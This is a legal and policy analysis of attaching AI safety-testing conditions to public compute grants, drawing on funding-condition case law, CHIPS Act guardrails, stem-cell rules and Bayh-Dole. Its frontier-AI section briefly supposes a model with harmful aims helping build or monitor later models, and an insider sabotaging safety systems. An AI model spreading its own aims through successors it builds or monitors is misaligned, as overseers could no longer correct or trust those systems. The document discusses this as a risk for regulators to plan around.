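Even a clear statute can't override the First Amendment. Three Supreme Court cases set out most of the test for funding conditions.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a rule that barred federally funded family planning projects from advising patients on abortion or referring them for one. Clinics and doctors objected that the rule censored them, but the Court reasoned that the government was only deciding which services to pay for. A clinic could still discuss or provide abortions if it kept that work physically and financially separate from the funded project.

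In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the condition covered much more than the funded work. Under the Solomon Amendment, a university could lose several kinds of federal funding if any part of it gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. A group of law schools objected because they opposed the military's policy on gay service members. The Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that a funding condition can't be unconstitutional if Congress could constitutionally have imposed the same duty directly. Congress could have ordered universities to admit recruiters because that requirement regulated the law schools' conduct rather than their speech. The schools might have to send a few emails or put up notices for the recruiters, but the Court treated that speech as incidental.

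In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to two, a requirement that organisations taking federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several of the organisations wanted to stay neutral, partly because they worked with sex workers. The Court said Congress could specify what its money was for, but couldn't use it to control an organisation's speech outside the funded programme. The government had suggested that an organisation could set up an affiliate without the policy, but the Court said this didn't help a recipient that still had to profess the belief as its own.

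How much of an organisation a condition covered didn't decide these cases by itself. The recruiting rule applied to entire universities and was upheld. The rule on prostitution failed because it made organisations state a belief and follow it in their privately funded work. A condition on public compute could fail for the same reason if it required a developer to declare that advanced AI is dangerous, or to oppose the release of model weights. Requiring the developer to hand over a model for testing looks more like the recruiting rule, though a developer would dispute that.

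### How courts treated the DEI certifications

The DEI certifications have also led to conflicting First Amendment rulings. In April 2025 the Northern District of Illinois, in *Chicago Women in Trades v. Trump*, blocked the Labor Department from enforcing a certification. The plaintiff, a charity that trains women for construction and similar jobs, argued that the certification reached beyond government-funded activities. The court objected to the word "promoting" because, even if the term covered only illegal programmes, people generally have a right to argue for breaking the law unless they are inciting others to do it, according to Nonprofit Issues' *IL Court requires funding for women in trades*. The court did not rule on the argument about Congress's spending power.

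The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, heard the government's appeal in January 2026. The National Law Review's *Still No Answers* (2026) reports that the judges were hardest on the government, which couldn't explain what separated lawful from unlawful DEI. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet.

The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in February 2026, in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*. It lifted an injunction that the city of Baltimore and two associations had won against the executive orders. The judges accepted that the plaintiffs could sue over the certification term because they might lose money. However, the term gave the judges "some pause, but not enough" to block it, according to Ballard Spahr's *DEI Executive Orders Under Fire* (2026). The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that the term covers only programmes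 that already break the law, and that a recipient can still sue if an agency misuses it. Another firm, Patterson Belknap, says the court closely followed a 2025 decision from Washington, D.C., in *National Urban League v. Trump*.

More recently, a federal judge in Maryland refused to block a separate order that makes contractors disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities", according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*. The judge found that the order's critics hadn't shown that it probably violated free speech.

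These cases help a testing condition less than they appear to. The Fourth Circuit considered a promise to obey laws that already applied, whereas a testing duty would be new. On the other hand, the Illinois court was worried about a ban on promoting ideas, and a test for chemical weapons knowledge doesn't ban promoting any idea.

### A developer-level testing condition in court

The government would lean heavily on *FAIR*. Letting evaluators run a model is conduct, like letting recruiters into a building, and the company can still say whatever it likes about the tests. Congress already requires drug and aircraft companies to prove that their products are safe, including products developed entirely with private money. It could probably require the same of AI developers under its power over interstate commerce. If so, it could make that requirement a condition of receiving public compute, regardless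 of who paid to train each model.

A developer would answer that the testing conditions do burden speech. Chatbots produce text, and at least one appeals court has treated computer code as protected speech (the Sixth Circuit, in *Junger v. Daley*, 2000). The company could say that its choices about how a model answers are editorial, and that it shouldn't have to reveal unfinished versions to the government. It would also have to hand over internal documents and perhaps describe the model's dangers in writing. Requiring all of this for models the public didn't pay for might look like the kind of leverage the Court rejected in *Alliance for Open Society*.

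A court could still strike down the condition even if the disclosures were kept confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state their major donors' names, even though the state was supposed to keep them private. In November 2026, the Seventh Circuit revived a challenge to an Illinois law that requires many nonprofits to publish demographic data about their boards, according to *Appeals court revives Trump challenge to Illinois’ nonprofit diversity disclosure law* (Miller, 2026). A lower court had dismissed much of the case, partly because it thought the plaintiffs weren't entitled to sue.

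The government probably has the better argument when it requires access for testing. The donor case was about people's freedom to support a cause without fear, and testing whether a chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent raises no obvious equivalent concern. Requiring written reports is legally riskier, especially if the company has to publish them or take a position on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation.

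The legally weakest part of a testing condition could be what it requires after the test. If a safety test covered political bias, and a company had to change what its unfunded chatbot said in order to keep its compute, the condition would control speech outside the programme. A drafter could avoid much of this problem by limiting the tests to specific dangerous capabilities. No court seems to have ruled on a testing condition of this kind, so this analysis is a prediction based on fairly dissimilar cases.

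The developer could also challenge the condition under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), which requires a condition to be related to the federal interest in the programme. It could argue that its chatbot has nothing to do with a chemistry project. The government would probably reply that the programme's purpose is safe AI development, which would be much more convincing if Congress had written that purpose into the law. The Ninth Circuit left a similar spending-power argument undecided.

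A company might also claim that handing over unreleased weights takes its trade secrets without compensation. The Supreme Court mostly rejected that argument from a pesticide maker in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), where the company had submitted data knowing how the government could use it. This is another reason for the agreement to state who will see the model. A company that can refuse the compute would struggle to argue that the offer was coercive.

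Public bodies elsewhere face different limits. In the UK, Parliament could require company-wide testing by statute, and courts can't strike down an Act as unconstitutional. An agency that added the duty itself would need legal power to do so, and would have to use that power reasonably, for a proper purpose, and in line with the Human Rights Act, which protects expression and property. EU institutions can act only within their treaty powers, and their measures must be proportionate. A duty to test every model a company makes in return for a few weeks on a public supercomputer might be hard to defend as proportionate unless it exempted models with little capacity for harm.

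## Chip subsidies: conditions that bind a company and its affiliates

Civil rights law usually covers a private company only at the plant that received federal aid. Congress applied much broader conditions in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offers $39 billion to rebuild chip manufacturing in the United States. A company that takes the money for a plant in Arizona must limit what it builds in China for ten years, and the limit also covers its parent and most of its sister companies. These conditions, usually called guardrails, are probably the closest precedent for a developer-level testing condition, because large technology companies accepted limits on work the public didn't fund.

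### The limit on new plants

Under the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives*, recipients can spend the subsidy only on the American facility described in their application. The limit on expansion therefore applies only to plants the subsidy did not pay for.

By the date of the award, the recipient must sign an agreement not to make any "significant transaction" that materially expands chip manufacturing in China or another country of concern. There are two exceptions for "legacy" chips, which for processors means the 28-nanometre generation or older. A company can keep its existing legacy plants, and it can build new legacy capacity that mostly serves the local market. NIST, which runs the programme, set "mostly" at 85% of output by value in its final rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). Chip companies had argued for 50%, or 70% at most.

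Companies had more success with the definition of "material expansion". NIST's proposed definition could have counted new equipment, but companies pointed out that they upgrade their machines all the time. The final rule counts only new cleanroom or other physical space that raises a plant's capacity by more than 5%, which is also easier to monitor. Three months later, NIST had to amend the definition to clarify that it covered new plants, according to Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology December 28, 2023* (2023). Anyone defining "model" for a testing duty could make the same mistake by focusing so much on fine-tuned variants that the definition doesn't clearly cover a model trained from scratch.

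The eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* applies the limit to "the covered entity and members of the affiliated group". Congress took the idea of an affiliated group from tax law, where it generally means companies linked by at least 80% ownership. Tax law normally excludes foreign companies from the group, but Congress included them here. If the American subsidiary of a Taiwanese chipmaker takes an award, the limit therefore covers the parent's plants too.

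NIST had proposed a 50% ownership test but dropped it after commenters pointed out that it didn't match the Act. A subsidiary in which the recipient has a 60% stake is now usually outside the limit, though NIST warned that the law might sometimes treat such a company's actions as the recipient's own.

### The limit on research and licensing

Recipients also can't knowingly do joint research with or license technology to a "foreign entity of concern", such as a company the Chinese government controls. This limit covers only technologies the Commerce Department has identified as a national security concern. NIST exempted patents, work on international standards, customer support and research within the corporate family. NIST still intended the limit to be wider than US export controls, so a recipient can lose its subsidy for research that is otherwise legal.

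In this part of the Act, Congress named only the recipient. NIST first proposed to cover affiliates anyway, and companies objected that it had no authority to do so. NIST conceded this but worried that a corporation could have one subsidiary take the subsidy while the parent or another subsidiary did the barred research.

NIST addressed this by adding terms to the funding agreements. The Commerce Department can demand safeguards or take back some or all of the money if the barred research is done by a company that controls the recipient, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it. NIST relied on a clause that lets the department make agreements "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate". The Ninth Circuit later read similarly general wording narrowly in the housing case. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2023) called NIST's standard "amorphous" and advised parent companies to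 check whether any subsidiary was accepting funds.

| Company | Limit on new plants | Limit on research and licensing |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient | Covered | Covered, with full repayment for a breach |
| A parent or sister company with an 80% link | Covered | Covered through extra terms, with repayment at the department's discretion |
| A subsidiary that the recipient owns 60% of | Usually not covered | Covered through extra terms, with repayment at the department's discretion |
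| A company in which the recipient has a small stake and no control | Usually not covered | Not covered |

Either test would cover a wholly owned sister company like the one training a biology model in the Genesis example, which the Energy Department's contract did not cover. The control test is safer to borrow for a testing duty, because a company could escape the 80% test by selling a quarter of a subsidiary.

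### Repayment and monitoring

A recipient must tell the Commerce Department about any planned expansion in a country of concern, even if it thinks an exception applies. The department then has 90 days to decide whether the plan breaks the agreement. If it does, the company has 45 days to prove that it has dropped the plan, and otherwise it must repay the whole award. The department can waive repayment if the company agrees to measures that reduce the security risk. It cannot do so when the recipient itself does barred research, because the Act requires full repayment.

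NIST expected all this to cost very little. It assumed companies would send at most ten notifications a year, which would take two hours each and cost the government about $110,000 in total. NIST also thought a secret expansion was unlikely, because a new chip plant needs expensive equipment and several years of work, and the trade press follows the industry closely.

An AI model is much easier to hide than a chip factory. A developer can train one in an ordinary data centre and keep it for internal use, so a company-wide testing duty would depend on the developer listing its models honestly and on somebody checking the list. Repayment is also less straightforward for compute than for money. Nobody can return 90 days of processor time, so the agreement would have to set a price for it in advance.

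### What the large recipients accepted

Intel's awards totaled up to $7.865 billion for projects in Arizona, Oregon, New Mexico and Ohio. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC got $6.6 billion and the American memory maker Micron about $6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House won't ask for ownership stake in TSMC or Micron*.

In their comments on the rule, companies mostly argued about how the guardrails would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), for example, wanted more flexibility for older-technology plants. NIST left some details to be negotiated with each company. Each agreement lists the company's existing plants and their capacity, and sets its own threshold for a "significant transaction", after companies complained that the proposed $100,000 was too low.

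No company seems to have publicly refused an award because of the guardrails. This is fairly weak evidence that companies found them acceptable, because a company that decided not to apply would have had no reason to announce it. The guardrails also placed no burden on most recipients. NIST estimated that fewer than ten firms based outside the countries of concern had plants in those countries.

There was more resistance in August 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government should get shares in return for the subsidies. TSMC executives discussed giving back their subsidies if the administration asked to become a shareholder, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Standard's *Trump administration is not eyeing equity in TSMC Micron official says*. A TSMC spokesperson said the company had never discussed a government stake with the United States, according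 to CNA's *TSMC's Wei says U.S. will not ask for stake in company*. Both accounts could be true if the executives talked only among themselves. An official then said the government wouldn't seek shares from companies that were increasing their American investment, which spared TSMC and Micron.

If the Journal was right, TSMC was willing to accept the guardrails for $6.6 billion but might have refused to give up shares for the same money. It could afford to refuse, since the subsidy was 4% of the $165 billion it planned to invest in Arizona.

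### Intel's new terms and the 2026 awards

Intel gave the government shares under an August 2025 agreement, in which the government would pay the company about $8.87 billion in total, according to Intel (2025). This included $5.695 billion that Intel received early from its CHIPS award, and most of the rest was for a separate programme of secure chips for the government.

In exchange for the shares, the Commerce Department also released Intel from most of its earlier obligations. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the new contract dropped the construction milestones, a requirement to share some profits with the government, and workforce policies that went beyond what the law required. It kept both guardrails, including the department's right to demand repayment.

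The two sides had agreed to release Intel as far as the law allowed, so most of the remaining conditions were ones Congress had required. If an agency adds a company-wide testing duty on its own initiative, a later administration could similarly trade it away for something it wants more. A duty written into the statute would be harder to trade away.

Shares have since become a common condition. In July 2026 the department signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million in research funding, and planned to take a minority stake in each (Channel NewsAsia's *US signs letters of intent worth $874 million to boost semiconductor research*). In October it planned four more awards, worth up to $389 million, on condition that it received non-voting shares (ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*). It also amended GlobalFoundries' award of up to $1.5 billion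 and separately agreed to take about 4% of the company (ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award*). But Mondaq's *CHIPS Act Funding Opportunities* describes a programme for chip suppliers that still offers funding without taking a stake.

A small non-voting stake in an AI developer wouldn't normally let the government inspect unreleased models, so the government would still need a testing clause. Government ownership can also cause problems for a company far from the funded plant. Intel, which earned 76% of its revenue outside the United States, warned investors that the government's stake might bring extra regulation in other countries, for instance under foreign subsidy laws, according to Capital Brief's *Intel warns US govt stake could impact international sales*.

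### Section 889 and government contracts

Another US law attaches a company-wide duty to government contracts instead of subsidies. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 covers telecoms and video equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. Agencies can't buy the equipment, and since August 2020 they can't sign a contract with a company that uses it as a substantial or essential part of any system.

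The ban applies even if the equipment has nothing to do with the contract. For example, a company that sells software to the Army generally can't run a Huawei network in an office that serves only private customers. The ban is narrower than the CHIPS guardrails in one respect, because the 2020 rules applied it to the company that signs the contract and not to its affiliates.

The same section treats grants differently. A grant recipient can't spend the grant on the listed equipment but can keep using equipment it bought with its own money. Congress therefore set a company-wide duty for contractors and something close to a project-level duty for grant recipients, even though the equipment is equally risky either way.

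Section 889 also imposes a simpler duty than testing would. Replacing equipment may cost a company a lot, but after that it mostly has to avoid buying more, whereas a testing duty would apply to each new model.

### When a company-wide duty is worth accepting

NIST didn't estimate what the guardrails would cost recipients, because applicants "are expected to weigh the private costs and benefits" themselves. Likewise, a developer will accept a company-wide duty in exchange for public compute if the compute is worth more to it than the duty costs.

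Suppose a government offers a developer 5,000 processors for 90 days, running day and night. That comes to 10.8 million processor-hours, worth $21.6 million at $2 an hour. Suppose also that each safety test costs the developer $500,000 in staff time and computing and delays the model's release by two weeks, and that an ordinary model earns $100,000 a week in profit while the flagship earns $20 million a week. These figures are all assumptions, chosen to illustrate the bargain.

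| What the developer must test | Cost of tests | Cost of delay | Value of compute minus both costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | $20.9 million |
| Six ordinary models | $3 million | $1.2 million | $17.4 million |
| Five ordinary models and the flagship | $3 million | $41 million | −$22.4 million |

Covering six ordinary models instead of one barely affects the decision. Replacing one of the six with the flagship turns a good offer into a bad one, almost entirely because of the delay. Even if the compute were worth $4 an hour, the developer would lose slightly by accepting.

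The estimated cost of delay may be too high, if customers buy the model two weeks later, or too low, if a rival launches first and keeps them. Still, the example suggests that a state should worry more about how long its tests take than about how many models they cover. With the other figures unchanged, the developer would break even if the flagship's delay fell to about six days. If the testers worked alongside the company's own checks and caused no delay, testing all six models would cost $3 million and the developer would gain $18.6 million.

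How long the duty lasts also matters. The limit on new chip plants lasts ten years. If a testing duty outlasted the 90 days of compute, a developer that released a second flagship while the duty still applied would pay another $40.5 million and get nothing more in return.

### Small and large developers

A start-up with one or two ordinary models gains from the offer under any of the three scopes. The compute may also be worth more to it than the market price if it couldn't have raised the money to rent that many processors. A university group is in a similar position and may have no commercial launch to delay.

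A large developer can rent processors, so free ones are usually worth no more to it than the rent they save. The $21.6 million in the example is about 0.4% of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The firms with the most capable models may therefore need public compute least, and they also have the most to lose from a delay. A grant of this size with a company-wide condition would mostly attract developers with little to test.

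If the large developer declines, the state doesn't get to test even the chemistry model, which a condition limited to that model would have covered. But the state still has the compute and can offer it to somebody else.

The state could also offer something that a large developer can't easily buy. This might be processors during a chip shortage or, at other times, federal land with faster permits, as under the 2025 order. Government contracts might also work, as they do under section 889, if the developer wants the government as a customer.

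## Stem cells and patents: how institutions separated funded from unfunded work

Unlike the chip guardrails, which limited what a company did with its own money, the federal limit on embryonic stem-cell research from August 2001 to March 2009 applied only to work that federal money supported. Scientists could lawfully do the same experiments with private or state money, so universities had to keep the two kinds of work separate. The federal rule on patents from funded research also covers only the funded project, but it uses a different test for what belongs to it.

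### The limit on federal money

Embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body. Researchers take them from embryos a few days old, which destroys the embryo, and can then grow them indefinitely as a "line". Every year since the 1990s, Congress had renewed a ban on federal money for research that destroys embryos. On 9 August 2001, President Bush allowed federal funding for work on existing lines, but not on newer ones.

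NIH kept a registry of the stem cell lines eligible for federally funded research. Researchers could buy only one or two of them in spring 2002 and 12 by September 2003, according to NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Many scientists wanted newer lines, partly because laboratories had grown the registered ones on mouse cells, which might have contaminated them. President Obama reversed the restriction on 9 March 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009).

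Until then, federal money couldn't support work on the ineligible lines "either directly or indirectly". The ban on indirect support was harder to comply with, because federal grants also pay a share of a university's lighting, library and administration costs. A privately funded project in an ordinary university building nearly always benefits from some of that money.

### NIH's accounting answer

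NIH treated the separation mostly as an accounting problem. A scientist with a federal grant could even create new stem cell lines in her usual university laboratory, as long as the university charged every cost, including a share of the overheads, to non-federal money. If she spent 30% of her time on lines ineligible for federal funding, 30% of her salary had to come from non-federal sources. Her federal grant couldn't pay for supplies, equipment or conference travel for that work either.

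In *How to Conduct Non-Federal Stem Cell Research*, Kenney (2005) explained the overheads with an imaginary university that spends $50 million a year on direct research costs, such as salaries and supplies, and has agreed a 60% overhead rate with the government.

| Type of research | Direct costs | Overheads at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded projects | $35 million | $21 million |
| Ineligible stem-cell projects | $1 million | $0.6 million |
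| Other non-federal projects | $14 million | $8.4 million |

The $0.6 million is an average, not a measurement of the overheads the stem-cell work used. Kenney supposed that the work actually used $800,000. The other projects would then have to cover the extra $200,000, and if they shared it in proportion to their direct costs, federal grants would pay about $143,000 of it. In his reading, NIH accepted the average anyway. The claim that no federal money supported the research therefore depended partly on an accounting convention. A testing condition would need a similar convention for models trained only partly on public compute.

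NIH's guidance didn't cover buildings or equipment that a university had bought directly with a federal grant, or shared facilities that federal money subsidised. Kenney advised universities to be cautious about these and to think about how an arrangement would look to people who weren't accountants. A university that made an innocent mistake would probably only have to repay the money, but one that knowingly cheated could face a fraud claim. He thought most institutions would worry at least as much about their reputations as about these penalties.

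### Separate laboratories, and what they cost

Many universities went further than NIH asked. In its guidance, UC Davis acknowledges that NIH allowed shared space but directs researchers to use separate space. The university put red labels on federally funded equipment that stem-cell researchers couldn't use. Harvard instead used red stickers to mark equipment that those researchers could use, even staplers, Inside Higher Ed reported in 2006. Harvard also set up a separate accounting system. The University of Minnesota calculated the cost of lighting its stem-cell areas so that it could subtract that amount from the government's bill. It hadn't needed to duplicate much equipment, because many of its stem-cell researchers were new and had new machines.

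The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) first kept the work in a separate part of an existing laboratory, then rented a small off-campus site (UCSF 2008). In December 2002 a storm cut the power there for several days. The campus had backup generators, but the team believed that federal rules barred it from bringing the cells onto campus, so the cells died. They were thought to be the first embryonic stem-cell lines grown on human cells instead of mouse cells. Team leader Susan Fisher said the loss set her laboratory back nearly two years, according to UCSF's *Breaking Ground* (2008).

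Fisher then moved the work to Geron, a biotech company that helped fund it. For three years, members of her team made the 30-mile trip several times a week, often in the middle of the night, because the cells needed regular care. The trips ended in 2006, and the team later worked on campus in a $5 million centre that UCSF had built without federal money.

UCSF described the federal rules as a ban on creating new stem cell lines in any building that housed federally funded research. NIH's guidance allowed this work in such buildings, at least by 2004. Perhaps NIH hadn't yet made this clear in 2002, or UCSF was being careful. An unclear boundary can lead cautious institutions to take expensive precautions that the funder doesn't want.

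California paid for a lot of the separation. In June 2007 the state's stem-cell agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), approved more than $50 million for shared laboratories at 17 institutions (CIRM, *First Stem Cell Research Facilities Grants Approved*, 2007). UCSF's share was about $3.9 million, including $1.25 million for a training course. The rest would nearly double the size of a 1,147-square-foot laboratory that UCSF had remodelled with its own money (O'Brien, *CIRM awards new grant to UCSF human embryonic stem cell program*, 2007). Only part of this spending was the cost of separation, because a growing field would have needed new laboratories anyway.

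The research continued, but more slowly at first. UCSF still created 11 new lines between 2001 and 2007. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the national loss by counting later papers that cited the field's early breakthroughs and comparing them with citations in RNA interference, another new field, which the policy didn't affect. American output was 35–40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Output from researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, and the shortfall was smaller for papers with foreign co-authors than for purely American ones.

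The study measures the overall effect of the policy, so it can't distinguish the burden of running two laboratories from the loss of federal money. But the pattern makes sense if separating funded from unfunded work was easiest for institutions that could find other funding. A large AI developer with its own data centres would find this even easier.

### Open compliance, not evasion

The institutions separated the work openly and were not evading the restrictions. NIH published instructions on how to do it, and the universities labelled their equipment and kept records for auditors to check. CIRM's chairman openly described the new laboratories as a "safe harbor" for institutions that wanted to protect their federal funding. Evasion would have meant charging an NIH grant for work on ineligible cells, or hiding that a federal grant had paid for a microscope.

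The separation also met the government's aim, because the 2001 policy restricted only what taxpayers' money supported and left private research alone. A testing condition is usually meant to reduce danger, so the same open separation would defeat its purpose. Stricter penalties wouldn't help, because a developer that kept its best model on private chips would be complying with a model-level condition, just as UCSF complied with the stem-cell rules.

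### Patents and the Bayh-Dole Act

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, nonprofits and small businesses keep ownership of inventions from federally funded research. In return they must disclose each invention and report every year on their efforts to commercialise it, and the government can use it without paying royalties. The regulations generally extend these terms to large companies.

These duties apply to individual inventions, not to everything an institution invents. An invention is covered if someone "conceived or first actually reduced to practice" it in the funded work. Roughly, conceiving an invention means having a complete idea of it, and reducing it to practice means making it and showing that it works. Either is enough, so if a chemist thinks of a catalyst at her own expense and first makes it work under a federal grant, the government gets its rights in the catalyst.

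The Code of Federal Regulations, at 37 CFR 401.1, deals with private money in three situations:

- **A private sponsor adds money to a funded project.** The project's inventions are still covered, and keeping the two sums in separate accounts is "not a determining factor".
- **A private sponsor pays for a closely related project.** Its inventions are not covered if the project falls outside the "planned and committed activities" of the funded one and doesn't take anything away from it. It makes little difference if the private project runs at the same time or uses new knowledge from the public one.
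- **An inventor uses an instrument that a federal grant paid for.** The invention is not covered if the use doesn't interfere with the funded project or add to its cost, and only non-government money pays for the invention.

Under the regulation, using publicly funded knowledge in an invention does not by itself give the government rights to it. The stated reason is that most inventions build on many separate research efforts over many years. If any use of that knowledge gave the government rights, it could claim a share of almost every invention.

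The patent rule treats accounts in nearly the opposite way from the stem-cell policy. It depends mainly on whether the invention came out of the funded project, whereas the NIH policy depended mainly on who had paid for the work.

### An invention that falls outside

Suppose a university laboratory has a $1 million federal grant to study how a bacterium breaks down plastic. It spends $300,000 of the grant on an instrument and discovers which enzyme is responsible. A recycling company then pays $200,000 for a separate project to turn that discovery into an industrial process. The same professor leads both projects. For the company's project, her team uses the instrument at weekends, when the federal project doesn't need it, and the company pays for the staff time, supplies and running costs. During this project, the team invents a version of the enzyme that survives high temperatures.

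The government would probably have no rights in the new enzyme, because the team conceived it and first made it work in a private project that cost the federal project nothing. Public money did pay for the original discovery and the instrument, and the invention might have been impossible without them.

Small changes to the example would reverse the result. If the professor had fully worked out the heat-resistant version during the federal project, the government would have its rights even if the company paid for every experiment afterwards. The only evidence of when the professor worked it out may be a notebook and the professor's memory. The government would also have its rights if the company had added its $200,000 to the federal project to speed it up.

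The stem-cell rules would have been stricter about the instrument. At the University of California, San Diego, for example, researchers couldn't use equipment on ineligible lines if federal money had paid for any part of it, according to the university's *Use of Federally Funded Equipment for Stem Cell Research* (2007).

The patent regulations also aren't meant to apply when someone merely uses a government-owned research facility and gets the normal technical help, whether or not they pay. A start-up with free time on a public supercomputer but no grant would therefore seem to have no obligations to the government under these rules for what it invents there, although the access agreement could set its own terms. A testing condition that copied the Bayh-Dole approach with this exception intact could miss one of the most common kinds of public compute.

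### Unreported inventions and a disputed membrane

The government learns about funded inventions mostly from recipients' reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed more than 2,000 patents from 1997 and drew on a draft audit of 12 large NIH grantees. Its report, *Technology Transfer* (1999), found that contractors, grantees and federal agencies weren't complying with the reporting rules. The government's records were inaccurate and incomplete, and it didn't always know about inventions it had a right to use for free.

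The evidence is old and doesn't show how many recipients hid inventions on purpose. Many of the failures to disclose could be bad paperwork. But the problems have continued. GAO's *Federal Research* (2015) described them at the Energy Department, and Thompson Grants' *Not All NIFA Grantees Are Complying with Bayh-Dole Act* (2018) reported non-compliance among recipients of Agriculture Department research money. In March 2026 NIST published an optional sample form for disclosing inventions. GAO (2026) thought the form might make submissions more consistent and complete, which suggests that many were still inconsistent or incomplete.

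The comparison with Bayh-Dole is discouraging for a testing condition that relies on self-reporting. Bayh-Dole recipients have a fairly good reason to report honestly, because they usually get to keep what they report and can lose ownership of what they don't. An AI developer that reports a model gets only a safety test and perhaps a delay.

Audits also tend to miss the inventions that are hardest to classify, because a company that believes its work was private won't mention a grant in the patent. These cases can surface much later, in lawsuits. In *FilmTec v. Hydranautics* (1992), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, had to decide who owned a water-purification membrane. The inventor, John Cadotte, had worked on a government contract at a nonprofit research institute before joining FilmTec, which he had co-founded. FilmTec held the patent and sued a competitor for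 infringement.

The case depended largely on when Cadotte had conceived the membrane. The court decided that he had conceived it under the government contract, so the invention belonged to the United States and FilmTec could not enforce the patent. The court applied an older law on desalination research rather than Bayh-Dole, but both laws raise the question of whether an idea came from funded work. The answer came more than ten years after the patent was issued, and only because the competitor had a strong reason to look into the membrane's history. An answer that late would be useless to someone testing the safety of an AI model.

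### Boundaries that someone can check

The stem-cell limit was workable because most of what it covered was physical or recorded in the accounts, so an auditor could check it. A university could keep the cells in a separate room, label the microscopes and split salaries by hours worked, though this was expensive and sometimes silly.

Separating what people learned was much harder. UC Davis applied the funding ban to DNA, proteins and other products extracted from the ineligible cells, but it did not count data as a product. It also barred students on federal training grants from ineligible projects, because it considered it impractical to separate their training from their research. The patent regulation mostly relies on identifying the project in which an invention was conceived or first worked, rather than on tracking knowledge. Even that can be hard to prove, as the FilmTec case shows.

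A model-level testing condition would have similar strengths and weaknesses. A public supercomputer normally keeps logs of who used which processors and for how long, so the state can check whether a developer did a training run there. The agreement could also require a record of any weights or datasets that leave the facility, much as UC Davis required logs for shared equipment. Recording what the developer's engineers learned there would be far harder. If they later used that knowledge to train a model privately, a rule like Bayh-Dole's would probably treat that model as private.

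## Frontier AI laws and testing agreements: covering models or covering developers

A model-level testing condition works only if someone can trace which models belong to the funded work, and the patent cases show that this can be hard. Lawmakers regulating the most advanced AI systems face a similar choice between covering particular models and covering the companies that make them. California and New York combine the two approaches, placing most duties on large companies but applying them only to models trained with a very large amount of compute. The US government's own testing also covers leading models regardless of who paid for the chips, though developers take part voluntarily.

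### The case for regulating developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI (the most advanced systems) should apply to large developers rather than to individual models. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely this way. Their products change quickly, and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI has more in common with banking than with drugs.

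They argue, in part, that models change too fast for a fixed legal definition. Most proposals identify advanced models by the amount of compute used in training. But OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, got much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from using more compute to "think" before each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and maths, yet it was almost certainly too small to be covered by SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that same month. The list of companies at the frontier changes much more slowly than their technology.

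Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a very capable AI agent that has no secret knowledge about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. A tester who examined only one could miss the danger of using both. A system of a hundred small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even though each used little compute.

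Other risks come from how a company behaves. It might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might use an unreleased model internally to trade on financial markets. If a model with harmful aims helps build or monitor later models, the problem can spread through everything the company makes.

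Finally, a "new model" is hard to define. Developers constantly fine-tune existing models, combine them and add software around them, and nobody wants a full review after every small change. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything they are training, storing or deploying. Developers would also report any big decision made between those reports, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

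Covering the whole developer works better for reporting than for testing. Evaluators need a particular version of a model to test, and the developer may change it the following week. A testing agreement still has to specify which version the developer hands over and how big a change requires another test. A condition on public compute could combine both approaches by requiring regular reports on the whole company and giving testers the right to choose models from those reports.

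### A billion-dollar trigger and its weak points

As an example of a trigger, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. OpenAI's estimated spending on compute alone would have easily passed that threshold in 2024, while most start-ups and university groups would fall far below it.

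Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, which they think could be a sensible intermediate step. A developer would come under the rules by training one model with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) or with compute that cost at least $100 million. The rules would then cover the company's risky activities in general, including those unrelated to that model.

A condition on public compute applies when a developer accepts the compute, but a spending threshold could still help determine which models it covers. Recipients spending less than $1 billion could submit only the models they trained on public compute, while those spending more would also submit their other powerful models. A university lab then wouldn't have to test everything it makes, and a large company couldn't satisfy the condition by submitting one minor model. However, the companies with the broadest testing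 requirements would also be the most able to decline the compute.

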